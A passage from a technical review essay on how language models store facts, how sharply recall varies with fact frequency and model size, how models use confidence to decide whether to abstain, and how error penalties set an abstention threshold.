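Small models already do well in tier 1, so extra size adds little there, and the open models mostly fail in tiers 6 and 7. The middle tiers are where size makes the difference. Li describes accuracy in each tier with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs, and levels off:

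accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

N is the number of parameters, L is the level at which the curve flattens out, m is the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half of L, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With a very large k, the rise would be almost vertical. Each tier has its own m, so as models grow, one tier after another goes from mostly unknown to mostly known. The average of seven such curves is close to a straight line. Overall accuracy rises by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, even though no single tier rises that steadily.

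Li calls the tiers step functions, which seems too strong. In tier 3, accuracy rises from near zero in models with under a billion parameters to 97% in the largest open ones, but that rise is spread across a thousandfold increase in model size. Li's test design also makes the steps look tidier than they are. Li put each question in the tier where a larger landmark model first answered it correctly, which builds in some of the pattern. Li also discarded the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that they were probably ambiguous. Some may be, but half-known facts would produce the same pattern, since each landmark answered only once and could be right or wrong by chance. The filter would therefore tend to remove half-known facts.

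Like other accuracy scores, these depend on both what a model knows and how cautious it is about answering. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, compared with 74% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Li attributes the drop mostly to the newer model declining more questions rather than knowing less.

### Each fact has its own bar

A subject's popularity is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it. Li compared questions whose answer is a name with questions whose answer is a founding or opening year, and grouped them by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the subject. For subjects in one to five editions, the models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right on average. For subjects in 16 or more, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but rarely mentions when it opened.

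Li's explanation is that models learn a fact only if that fact itself appears often enough in the training data, however famous its subject is. Differences between kinds of subject fit this explanation. At the same level of Wikipedia coverage, models did about 20 percentage points better than expected on the founding years of journals and 31 points worse on the founding years of places. Li suggests that bibliographies repeat details about journals many times, while a town's founding date usually appears in one paragraph of its history section.

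Researchers' names follow the same pattern. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists. On average, 7% of the models recognized a scientist with fewer than 100 citations, compared with 38% for those with 1,000 to 4,999 and 59% for those with 10,000 or more. But no citation count separates the scientists who are recognized from those who aren't. All the models recognized Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations in Li's data and created FlashAttention, which is widely used software. Only 18% recognized Dan Suciu, who has 24,000. Citations and a related index together explain about 35% of the variation in recognition. Some of the rest is probably due to errors in the citation data, which sometimes merges people who share a name.

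These percentages are shares of models, not of repeated answers from one model. If half of the models recognize a scientist, those models may know the scientist well and the rest not at all.

### Dates near the training cutoff

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and the model can't have stored anything that happened later. This seems to be the only truly sharp boundary. Knowledge probably starts to thin out well before the cutoff, though, because people keep writing about an event for years, and the data includes at most a month of writing about an event from the final month.

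There is less evidence that knowledge fades gradually near the cutoff than that it varies with popularity. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, wrote questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs that won or lost a given award between two dates. They chose many questions about 2017 to 2024 to test recent knowledge, and note that much less public training data covers 2024 than earlier years. All the models they tested did better on timeless questions than on questions with a time limit. That fits the idea that models learn best what the training text repeats most. But a time limit also adds a condition to check, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recency. It also doesn't show how accuracy changes year by year up to a cutoff. A cleaner test would compare similar events from successive months, matched for how much attention they received.

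Li gives anecdotal evidence for the same conclusion. For three years, Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by students at Li's university. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. The models come from different companies, so the passage of time isn't the only possible explanation for the difference. Still, the comparison is a good example of how a model can learn that something exists well before it learns the details.

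Facts can also change after the cutoff. A model whose data ends in early 2024 will usually name Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister, because he held the office when the text was written. The model has an older fact in place of the newer one, rather than a gap.

### Recall rates that pile up at 0 and 1

Testing whether a model's knowledge of a single fact is sharp requires asking about that fact several times. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, a study of how models reason with corrected information, because they first needed to know which facts each model lacked. They took 1,500 complex problems, a third each from Wikidata, programming and mathematics, broke each problem into about four or five single facts, and turned each fact into a question. They asked eight models each question ten times. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with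 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o4-mini.

They call the share of right answers "knowledge confidence", which is the same as an observed recall rate. It clusters close to 1 for facts they classed as known and leans towards 0 for those they classed as unknown. They conclude that models are rarely uncertain, and either know a fact or are clearly aware that they don't.

This is the most direct evidence for sharp facts, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it. Feng and colleagues plotted the known and unknown facts separately, and their sorting rule itself increases the separation between the two groups. A fact counts as known if the right answer is the most common of the ten answers or ties for most common. An unknown fact can therefore have at most four right answers in ten, because some wrong answer must have come up more often. The rule doesn't require the known facts to cluster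 near 1, so that part of the finding is informative. But the plot doesn't show what share of all the facts falls in the middle.

The questions also differ from ordinary factual ones. Many ask for a programming function or the next step in a calculation, which the model may work out without having stored the answer. Feng and colleagues note that many of the Wikidata facts date from after the models' cutoffs. A model will fail on those whether its knowledge fades gradually or stops abruptly.

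A recall rate near 0 doesn't support the claim about awareness. It means that the model kept failing to give the right answer. The model may have abstained, guessed differently each time, or given the same wrong answer ten times, and Feng and colleagues grade all of these as failures. Testing whether a model has some internal sign that it doesn't recognize a name requires different measurements.

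The four-class scheme of Gekhman, Yona and colleagues put 40% of their facts in the two middle classes. This conflicts less with the previous result than it seems to. One right answer in 170 was enough to keep a fact out of their Unknown class, while a test with ten samples would usually score such a fact 0. Gekhman and colleagues also pooled ten prompts, so a fact that the model always gets right with one prompt and always gets wrong with another looks half-known.

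### A critical size for storing biographies

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of invented people, because it is hard to control how often each fact appears in real text. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so a model could get these right only by memorizing them. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, and each was reworded using one of five templates for that sentence.

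The team mixed these biographies with ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on the mixture. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of training text that came from the biographies. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the right answer exactly.

Gu and colleagues found that when the share of biographies in the training text was fixed, small models memorized almost nothing, but past a certain model size, accuracy quickly rose above 60%. This critical size was larger when the share was smaller. Accuracy also jumped when the model size was fixed and the share varied. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of its training text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Similar jumps appeared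 in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

To test whether the models had seen the biographies too few times, the team kept training a 70-million-parameter model at r = 0.2 until it had seen each one about 3,000 times. It still memorized almost none of them. An exact-match score can jump even when learning is smooth, because a nearly right answer scores zero. But the jump also appears in the model's loss on the biographies, which measures how much probability the model assigns to the right text and so gives partial credit for near misses.

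Oddly, removing biographies from the training data could raise accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing from one mixture, but its accuracy rose to 24% when the team kept only a quarter of the biographies, and to 40% when they kept 56%. Each remaining biography appeared more often in these smaller sets. When the team kept 62.5%, accuracy fell back to almost zero. A small difference in how often each fact appeared determined whether the model learned most of them or hardly any.

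### Why storage can jump

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and training pushes it to use each bit for either web text or biographies, whichever lowers the total loss more.

Suppose each biographical fact makes up a share p of the biography data. One more bit spent on these facts lowers the total loss by

r × p

This stays the same until the model has stored all of them, because each random fact is as useful as the next.

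Web text is different. A model learns the most useful patterns first, such as common words and grammar, so each extra bit is worth less than the last. If the loss on web text falls as a power of the capacity M already spent on it, with an exponent α, then one more bit lowers the total loss by

(1 − r) × A × α / M^(α+1)

where A is a constant. In a small model, M is small and this number is large, so every bit goes to web text and none to the biographies. As the model grows, the number shrinks until it equals r × p. From then on, every extra bit goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. Up to that point the model learns nothing about these people, even if it has easily enough capacity to store every one of them.

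The critical point for a single fact follows from the same equation. The share of the whole training text that a fact takes up is f = r × p. Setting the two values equal, and ignoring the factor 1 − r, which is close to 1 when the biographies are a small part of the mixture, gives

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The frequency with which a fact must appear for a model to learn it follows a power law. Multiplying the model's size by some factor divides the required frequency by a fixed power of that factor. To test this, the team made 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, some appearing far more often than others, and recorded the frequency at which accuracy first dropped below 80%. The measured power was 1.15. The theory predicted 1.28, based on how fast the loss on web text fell with model size. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

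They then looked for the same law in real models, using questions about Wikidata facts and measuring popularity by page views. For each model in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold generally fell with model size as a power law predicts, which supports the idea that bigger models know rarer facts, but not that their knowledge stops abruptly. Such a threshold can be found however gradually accuracy rises with popularity, and the model still misses 40% of the questions above it.

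The theory also doesn't determine whether the model stores part of every fact or only some facts completely. Suppose every fact has four equally likely answers, which takes two bits to store, and the model has room for only half the bits it needs. It could store half of the facts completely and nothing about the others, or it could store one bit about every fact, enough to narrow four answers down to two. The average loss is one bit per fact either way. But storing half of the facts completely gives a recall rate of 1 for those facts and 1/4 for the rest, while storing one bit about each gives 1/2 for all of them. Gu and colleagues looked only at the most probable answer, so their experiments don't settle which happens in practice.

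### How sharp facts add up to a slope

Gu and colleagues saw a jump because they gave all the facts the same frequency, so the facts all crossed the threshold together. Real facts vary widely in frequency, so they expect the jump to be less visible in real data, though each fact would still have its own threshold. This agrees with Li's idea of a separate threshold for every fact.

A hypothetical model might firmly know every fact stated at least 100 times in its training text and no others. If 90% of facts about capital cities, 60% of facts about football clubs and 10% of facts about village churches appear that often, the model's accuracy on those topics would be 90%, 60% and 10%. Accuracy would decline gradually across topics, even though the model knows each fact either firmly or not at all.

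Using popularity in place of frequency makes a sharp threshold look even more gradual. Suppose that popularity predicts how often a fact appears only to within about a factor of ten (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). About 16% of facts with a predicted 10 mentions will actually have 100 or more, compared with half of those with a predicted 100 and 84% of those with a predicted 1,000. A perfectly sharp threshold at 100 mentions would then appear as an S-shaped curve that rises from 16% to 84% over a hundredfold range of popularity, much like the gradual rises in Li's tiers.

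So one would expect this slope across topics if facts were sharp, but also if they became gradually less reliable as they got rarer. Plotting accuracy against popularity can't distinguish the two, however many questions one asks.

### A test using repeated answers

Asking each question several times distinguishes gradual fading from an abrupt stop, and it takes few repeats. Let p now stand for a question's true recall rate. The researcher asks each question n times, records the share of right answers, and calculates the variance of these shares across the topic's questions.

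The variance has two sources. The questions differ in their true recall rates, which contributes Var(p). Chance also moves each observed share up or down, and for a question with recall rate p the variance of n independent attempts is p(1 − p)/n. Averaging the chance part over all the questions and adding the two gives

variance of observed recall rates = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n

where E means the average over questions. Here is what the formula gives for three topics with 100 questions each, all with 60% accuracy, when n = 8.

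| The topic's 100 questions | Var(p) | E[p(1 − p)]/8 | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always right, 40 never right | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40 always right, 40 right half the time, 20 never right | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| All right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The extreme cases differ by a factor of eight. With 100 questions, chance would move either figure by only about 0.01, so there is little risk of confusing them. Even with two attempts per question, the figures would be 0.24 for the sharp topic and 0.12 for the half-known one.

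One attempt per question can't distinguish the three topics, because all three then have a variance of 0.24. Most of the evidence above has this problem. Li took one answer per question at temperature 0, and Gu and colleagues took the most probable continuation. Repeating a question at temperature 0 doesn't help, so the attempts have to be random samples, preferably at temperature 1.

A researcher can also turn the formula round to estimate how sharp a topic is. If the average accuracy is μ and the observed variance is V, then

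Var(p) = (nV − μ(1 − μ)) / (n − 1)

Dividing this by μ(1 − μ) gives a number that is 0 if the model partly knows every fact to the same degree and 1 if it knows each fact either fully or not at all. For the middle row of the table, the number is 0.14/0.24, or about 0.58.

A middling Var(p) is harder to interpret than an extreme one. Suppose the questions are multiple choice with four options, and the model firmly knows about 47 of the 100 facts and guesses at random on the other 53. Its accuracy is again 60%. The guessed questions have a recall rate of 25% instead of 0, which lowers Var(p) to 0.14, the same as in the middle row, even though the model's knowledge is perfectly sharp. It therefore helps to look at the whole distribution of recall rates as well as its variance, and to use questions whose answers are hard to guess.

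The result also depends on how the question is worded. If all eight attempts use the same wording, the test measures how sharp the model's knowledge is for that wording. If each attempt uses a random wording, p becomes the average recall rate across wordings. A fact that the model always gets right in six wordings out of ten, and always wrong in the other four, will then look half-known. Running the test both ways would show how much of the middle zone comes from sampling and how much from wording. It might also settle how far Feng and colleagues really disagree with Gekhman and colleagues.

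### Consistently wrong answers

The test counts only right answers, so a model that reliably gives a wrong answer gets the same score as one that knows nothing about the question. Repeating the question more times doesn't fix this. The model with data up to early 2024 would say "Rishi Sunak" eight times out of eight when asked who is prime minister, so its recall rate would be 0 even though it showed no sign of doubt.

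Li has some indirect evidence on how common such stable errors are. When two models both got an obscure question wrong, Li checked whether they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did. Close relatives, which appear to share the same underlying weights, gave the same wrong answer in roughly 30% to 55% of cases, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so in 56%. A wrong answer that stays the same from one version to the next looks like something the model has stored, while one that changes looks more like a guess. If so, stored errors and guesses may each make up a good share of the errors on rare facts.

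Disagreement among samples reveals only guesses, so a researcher running the test should record the wrong answers as well as how many answers were right.

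## How a model's confidence decides whether it answers

A researcher can ask a model the same question eight times and compare the answers, but a model replying to a user has only one attempt. To withhold a doubtful answer, it needs some signal of doubt as it processes the question, and that signal has to affect what it writes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied the link between confidence and answering in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The study had four phases and mainly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

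### The same questions with and without a way out

The team turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice, using another model to write three wrong options for each. Some wrong options are easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who received an engineering award in 2010.

In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options, and the team took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. These probabilities were much too high, so the team used another 1,000 questions to find a constant for each model. Dividing the model's raw scores by this constant brought its confidence into line with its accuracy. GPT-4o's corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.75. The team also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate the chance that the answer was right, in ten steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

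Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. The last row shows the average result expected if it had abstained on the same number of questions at random.

| GPT-4o on 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |
| Abstaining at random | 276 | 158 | 566 |

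Abstaining removed more than half of GPT-4o's right answers, and the model made only 24 fewer errors than it would have by abstaining at random. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 64% to 69%.

Kumaran and colleagues compared GPT-4o's Phase 1 confidence with other possible predictors of abstention, such as the question's topic and how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. One of the weak predictors was a difficulty score, the share of 20 runs with shuffled options in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, which is in effect a multiple-choice recall rate. GPT-4o's decision to abstain therefore depended much more on how confident it was on one occasion than on how reliably it could answer.

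Even confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, compared with 0.019 for the difficulty score. A value of 0 is no better than predicting the same abstention rate for every question, and 1 is a perfect prediction.

### Reading the abstention curve

The team described the decision with a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − C₅₀)/s))

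C is the model's confidence, and C₅₀ is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer and to abstain. The softness, s, is how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. With s close to 0, the model would always abstain just below C₅₀ and always answer just above it.

Kumaran and colleagues report that GPT-4o has an even-odds point of 77%, the confidence at which it abstains on half of questions, and a softness of about 20 points. With these values, it would abstain on 73% of questions at 57% confidence, 27% at 97%, and 24% even at 100%.

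It is more certain that the threshold is soft than where the even-odds point lies, meaning the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. In the paper's supplement, the fit that uses confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which puts this point at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The fit with all the predictors puts it at 77% when the others are at their averages. The 56% estimate looks too low, because GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions even though its average confidence was close to its 64% accuracy. But the gap between the two estimates is a good reason not to treat 77% as a precise property of the model.

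The even-odds point also varied widely between models. It was about 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 68% for Qwen 80B and 74% for DeepSeek 671B, while the softness stayed between 18 and 22 points. Abstention rates ranged from 27% for Gemma to 82% for DeepSeek. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the team left it out of the analysis.

Some of this caution came from the prompt, which told the models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact every question had a correct option. A neutral prompt would probably have produced fewer abstentions and lower even-odds points.

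### A soft rule or a noisy measurement

GPT-4o's curve is gradual because of differences between questions. At the same measured confidence, the model answered some questions and declined others. A soft rule, in which the model decides randomly when its confidence is near the threshold, can't explain this because GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, as did every other model except DeepSeek.

A perfectly sharp rule could produce almost the same curve of abstention against measured confidence as a graded rule with a softness of 20. This would happen if the model abstained exactly when its internal confidence was below 77%, but the researchers' measurement of that confidence had a random error with a standard deviation of 34 points.

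An error of 34 points is large, but Phase 1 confidence is only a rough guide to what a model computes once it can abstain. Gemma's highest confidence in Phase 1 correlated with its highest confidence in Phase 2 at 0.58 for questions it answered and 0.40 for questions it declined. Its internal activations in Phase 1 also predicted its later abstentions, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the team had accounted for its token probabilities and stated confidence. Something besides those two measures evidently matters to the decision, but Kumaran and colleagues don't know what it is.

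Asking a model the same question many times at temperature 1, with the option to abstain, could settle whether its abstention rule is soft or sharp, just as repeated questions can for knowledge itself. The model would sometimes answer and sometimes decline the same question if the rule were soft, but would nearly always do one or the other if the rule were sharp and the measurement of its confidence were noisy. A better measurement would make a sharp rule predictable but couldn't remove the randomness from a soft one.

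### Changing confidence from inside

In Phase 3, the team tested whether confidence affects abstention or only predicts it. They did this by changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took 25 questions on which Gemma had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak or absent. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The team subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a direction. They could then add this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtract it, while the model processed new questions, a technique called *steering*.

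Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Between these two settings, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If Gemma kept answering the questions it had answered in the low-confidence setting, about 51% of the additional answers were right, so about half of the abstentions it dropped had been on questions it could answer correctly.

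Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, to study how steering had this effect. They attribute 67% of it to steering moving probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in the abstention rule, which made Gemma abstain more or less often at the same confidence. They conclude that steering mainly changes confidence.

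That conclusion is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The team measured the first route by the change in the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining. But Gemma abstains whenever abstaining is its most probable option, so this gap determines whether it abstains. Almost any intervention that changed how often Gemma abstained would therefore appear to work through the first route.

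The steering direction has a similar problem, because the team used the same gap to choose the 50 questions. The direction may represent confidence in the answer or just a reluctance to pick the fifth option. Some evidence suggests it represents confidence, since the two groups of questions differed more in the probability of the best answer (64% against 29%) than in the probability of abstaining (12% against 27%). A cleaner test would be to build the direction from Phase 1, when the models couldn't abstain, and see whether it still changed abstention in Phase 2.

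### Thresholds in the prompt

In Phase 4, the team told the models to privately estimate the chance that their answer was right, and to answer only if that chance was above T%. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Choosing the fifth option now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may be more attractive than admitting ignorance.

GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its own confidence mattered about as much as T did. Its even-odds line was roughly

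T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with both T and C in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T = C. For an instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure, the equation gives C = 96%, so GPT-4o needed a confidence of about 96% to be as likely to answer as to abstain. At a confidence of 80%, it reached even odds when the threshold was only 46%. The curve was also softer than in Phase 2, at 31 points. The stricter thresholds bought little accuracy, as each 10-point increase in T raised the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o gave by about one point.

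A model that weighed its confidence and the threshold equally would have a multiplier of 1 rather than 1.80. DeepSeek's was close to 1, at 1.05, while Qwen's was 1.49 and Gemma's was 0.66. These figures depend on the team's corrected version of confidence, which may not be what a model compares with the threshold.

With the first version of the instruction, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold T reached 80%. The team then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show only that it can follow a threshold when the wording is favorable.

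In every model, verbal confidence ratings also helped predict abstention, even after the team controlled for token probability. Yet these ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60. The team also trained a probe on Gemma's activations to detect right answers. It reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and whatever it detected beyond the two confidence measures was unrelated to abstention. Gemma seems to act on its confidence, with no additional access to whether its answer is right.

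These results may not carry over to newer models or ordinary questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts told them to reply with a single digit, without reasoning first. The questions were also multiple choice, whereas an open question gives a model no options to compare. Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before it had seen the options, predicted neither of its confidence measures, so its confidence in this test came from processing the options.

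### Names the model recognizes

In open questions, a useful signal can appear as soon as the model has read a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this signal in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable thing.

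The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Certain features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of subject. A known-subject feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-subject feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

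These features affect whether a model declines to answer. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-subject feature made it invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. They also required a large intervention, about twice the size of the model's normal activations at that point.

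The features come from the base model, before any training as a chatbot, so chat training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to declining to answer. One possible mechanism involves attention heads, parts of the model that normally retrieve facts from the position of the subject's name. The unknown-subject feature makes them attend less to that position.

This is not evidence that models sort subjects sharply into known and unknown, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded the subjects in between, such as those for which the model got only one fact right. The autoencoder also sets any feature below a certain strength to zero, which can make a gradual signal look abrupt. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a graded score, on the grounds that a measure of exposure during training should rise steadily with the logarithm of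 a subject's popularity.

### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older Anthropic model, appears to decline questions by default. Its "can't answer" features activate for almost any user's question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model recognizes Michael Jordan's name and says he plays basketball, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it declines because nothing suppresses the default. Artificially activating the familiar-name features makes it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

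This would explain a common kind of error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the same model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name activated some of the known-name features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Weakening the known-name features enough made the model decline to answer.

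Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other mechanisms must also contribute. But this account plausibly explains how a model can decline questions about unfamiliar people and still make things up about celebrities.

### Recall and truth

If familiarity suppresses doubt, errors about familiar subjects should be the hardest to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates.

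The researchers divided the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. They blocked information from passing from the name to the point where the model produces the answer, and measured how much its predicted probabilities changed. A wrong answer counted as *associated* if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is an associated error, because the model has learned a real link between Obama and Chicago but applies it to the wrong question. An unassociated error is closer to a blind guess, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of an obscure person.

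Llama 3 gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The proportions of each depended heavily on how many Wikipedia page views the person had.

| Popularity | Right | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

About 1% of errors for the least popular people were associated, compared with 29% for the most popular. Errors were rarer for more popular people, but more likely to resemble right answers.

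Cheang and colleagues then tested several ways of separating right answers from each kind of error. The figures below are AUROCs for Llama 3.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Person's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |

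Every signal worked well on unassociated errors, or blind guesses, and poorly on associated errors, where token probability did no better than chance. Mistral showed the same pattern. After Llama 3 was trained to decline on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated errors. It declined about as many, 29.5%, of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The team concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

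Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors by requiring that they depend on the name at least as much as an average right answer does, so these errors were bound to resemble right answers somewhat. They acknowledge this for the flow of information from the name, but the two groups also overlapped in other measurements that played no part in the selection. A more important limit is that they tested two small models from 2024 on four kinds of fact about people.

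Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about internal signals in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained probes on different positions in a model's reply and found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, this probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for a Mistral model, compared with 0.76 for a probe at the end of the question and 0.66 for P(True).

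The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues didn't separate associated errors from blind guesses, and a probe can reach a high AUROC on a test with many blind guesses even if it misses most associated errors. When Cheang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error, their detectors also reached about 0.8. The position of the probed state also matters, because a state at the end of the question can reflect whether the model is likely to answer well, but only a state at or after the answer can reflect which answer it gave.

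Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one kind of task often failed on tasks that needed different skills, which is evidence against a single internal representation of truth. More recent work tends to support this. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) distinguishes familiarity with a subject from factual reliability in a family of Polish models. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ends with "Mostly Not", whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe did find extra knowledge in *Inside-Out*.

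### Familiar subjects and missing facts

A model might detect that a name is familiar more easily than it detects whether it knows a particular fact about that name. Training text can mention a name often enough to make it familiar while rarely giving the fact, as with Li's founding years. A model can also register a name as familiar before it has identified what the user is asking. To check whether it has the fact, it has to try to recall it, and it may recall a related but wrong fact instead.

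A model can appear to have good self-knowledge when it only recognizes familiar names. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about familiar people and gets 40 right, then answers 50 about unfamiliar people and gets 5 right. Its only signal is whether it recognizes the name, so its confidence is 80% on every question in the first group and 10% on every question in the second. This confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85, at the top of the range that Yona and colleagues consider typical. With a 75% confidence threshold, the model would answer all 50 questions about familiar people, including the 10 it gets wrong. With an 85% threshold, it would answer nothing, even if it would get those 40 answers right every time.

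## The abstention threshold and what graded knowledge does to it

Anyone who can quantify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer can calculate the threshold in an instruction like "answer only if you are more than 75% sure." The benefit of applying the threshold is harder to predict because it depends on how the model's recall rates are distributed and how well its confidence tracks them.

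### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the *error penalty*. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining always scores 0, so the model should answer when this expression is above 0, which means when p > (1 − p)L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

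p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The penalty that gives a threshold t is L = t/(1 − t). At L = 3, three right answers offset one wrong one, so a model that is right exactly 75% of the time scores zero on average.

If the penalty L for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), the expected score is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is 4p − 3 at a threshold of 75%. For the rodeo question, with a recall rate of five in eight, answering loses 0.5 points on average. It gains 0.25 points on average at L = 1, and 0.625 in a pub quiz, where wrong answers lose no points.

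Abstaining may deserve a penalty too, since the user still has to find the answer somewhere. If a correct answer gains V points, a wrong one loses W and abstaining loses A, the model should answer when p > (W − A)/(V + W). With V = 1, W = 3 and A = 0, the threshold is 75% again. If A rises to 1, the same as V, the threshold falls to 50%.

Chow described this rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). These systems assign an input, such as an image, to a class or reject it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the system rejects an input when the expected cost of classifying it exceeds the cost of rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.25, the system should reject any input with more than a 25% chance of error, which is the same as the 75% rule.

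Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. When the threshold rises a little, the system stops answering questions on which its confidence was just above the old threshold. If it is calibrated, that confidence gives the share of those answers that would have been right, and the rest would have been wrong. For example, if a calibrated model answers 35 questions in 100 at a threshold of 65% and 25 at a threshold of 75%, the ten it drops had confidences of around 70%, so about three of those answers would have been wrong. This method needs no answer key, but its accuracy depends on how well the model is calibrated.

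*Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that a single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. On remote-sensing images, using a separate threshold for each class gave better results. For a language model, the equivalent of a class might be a topic or a kind of fact.

### Tests that set the penalty at zero

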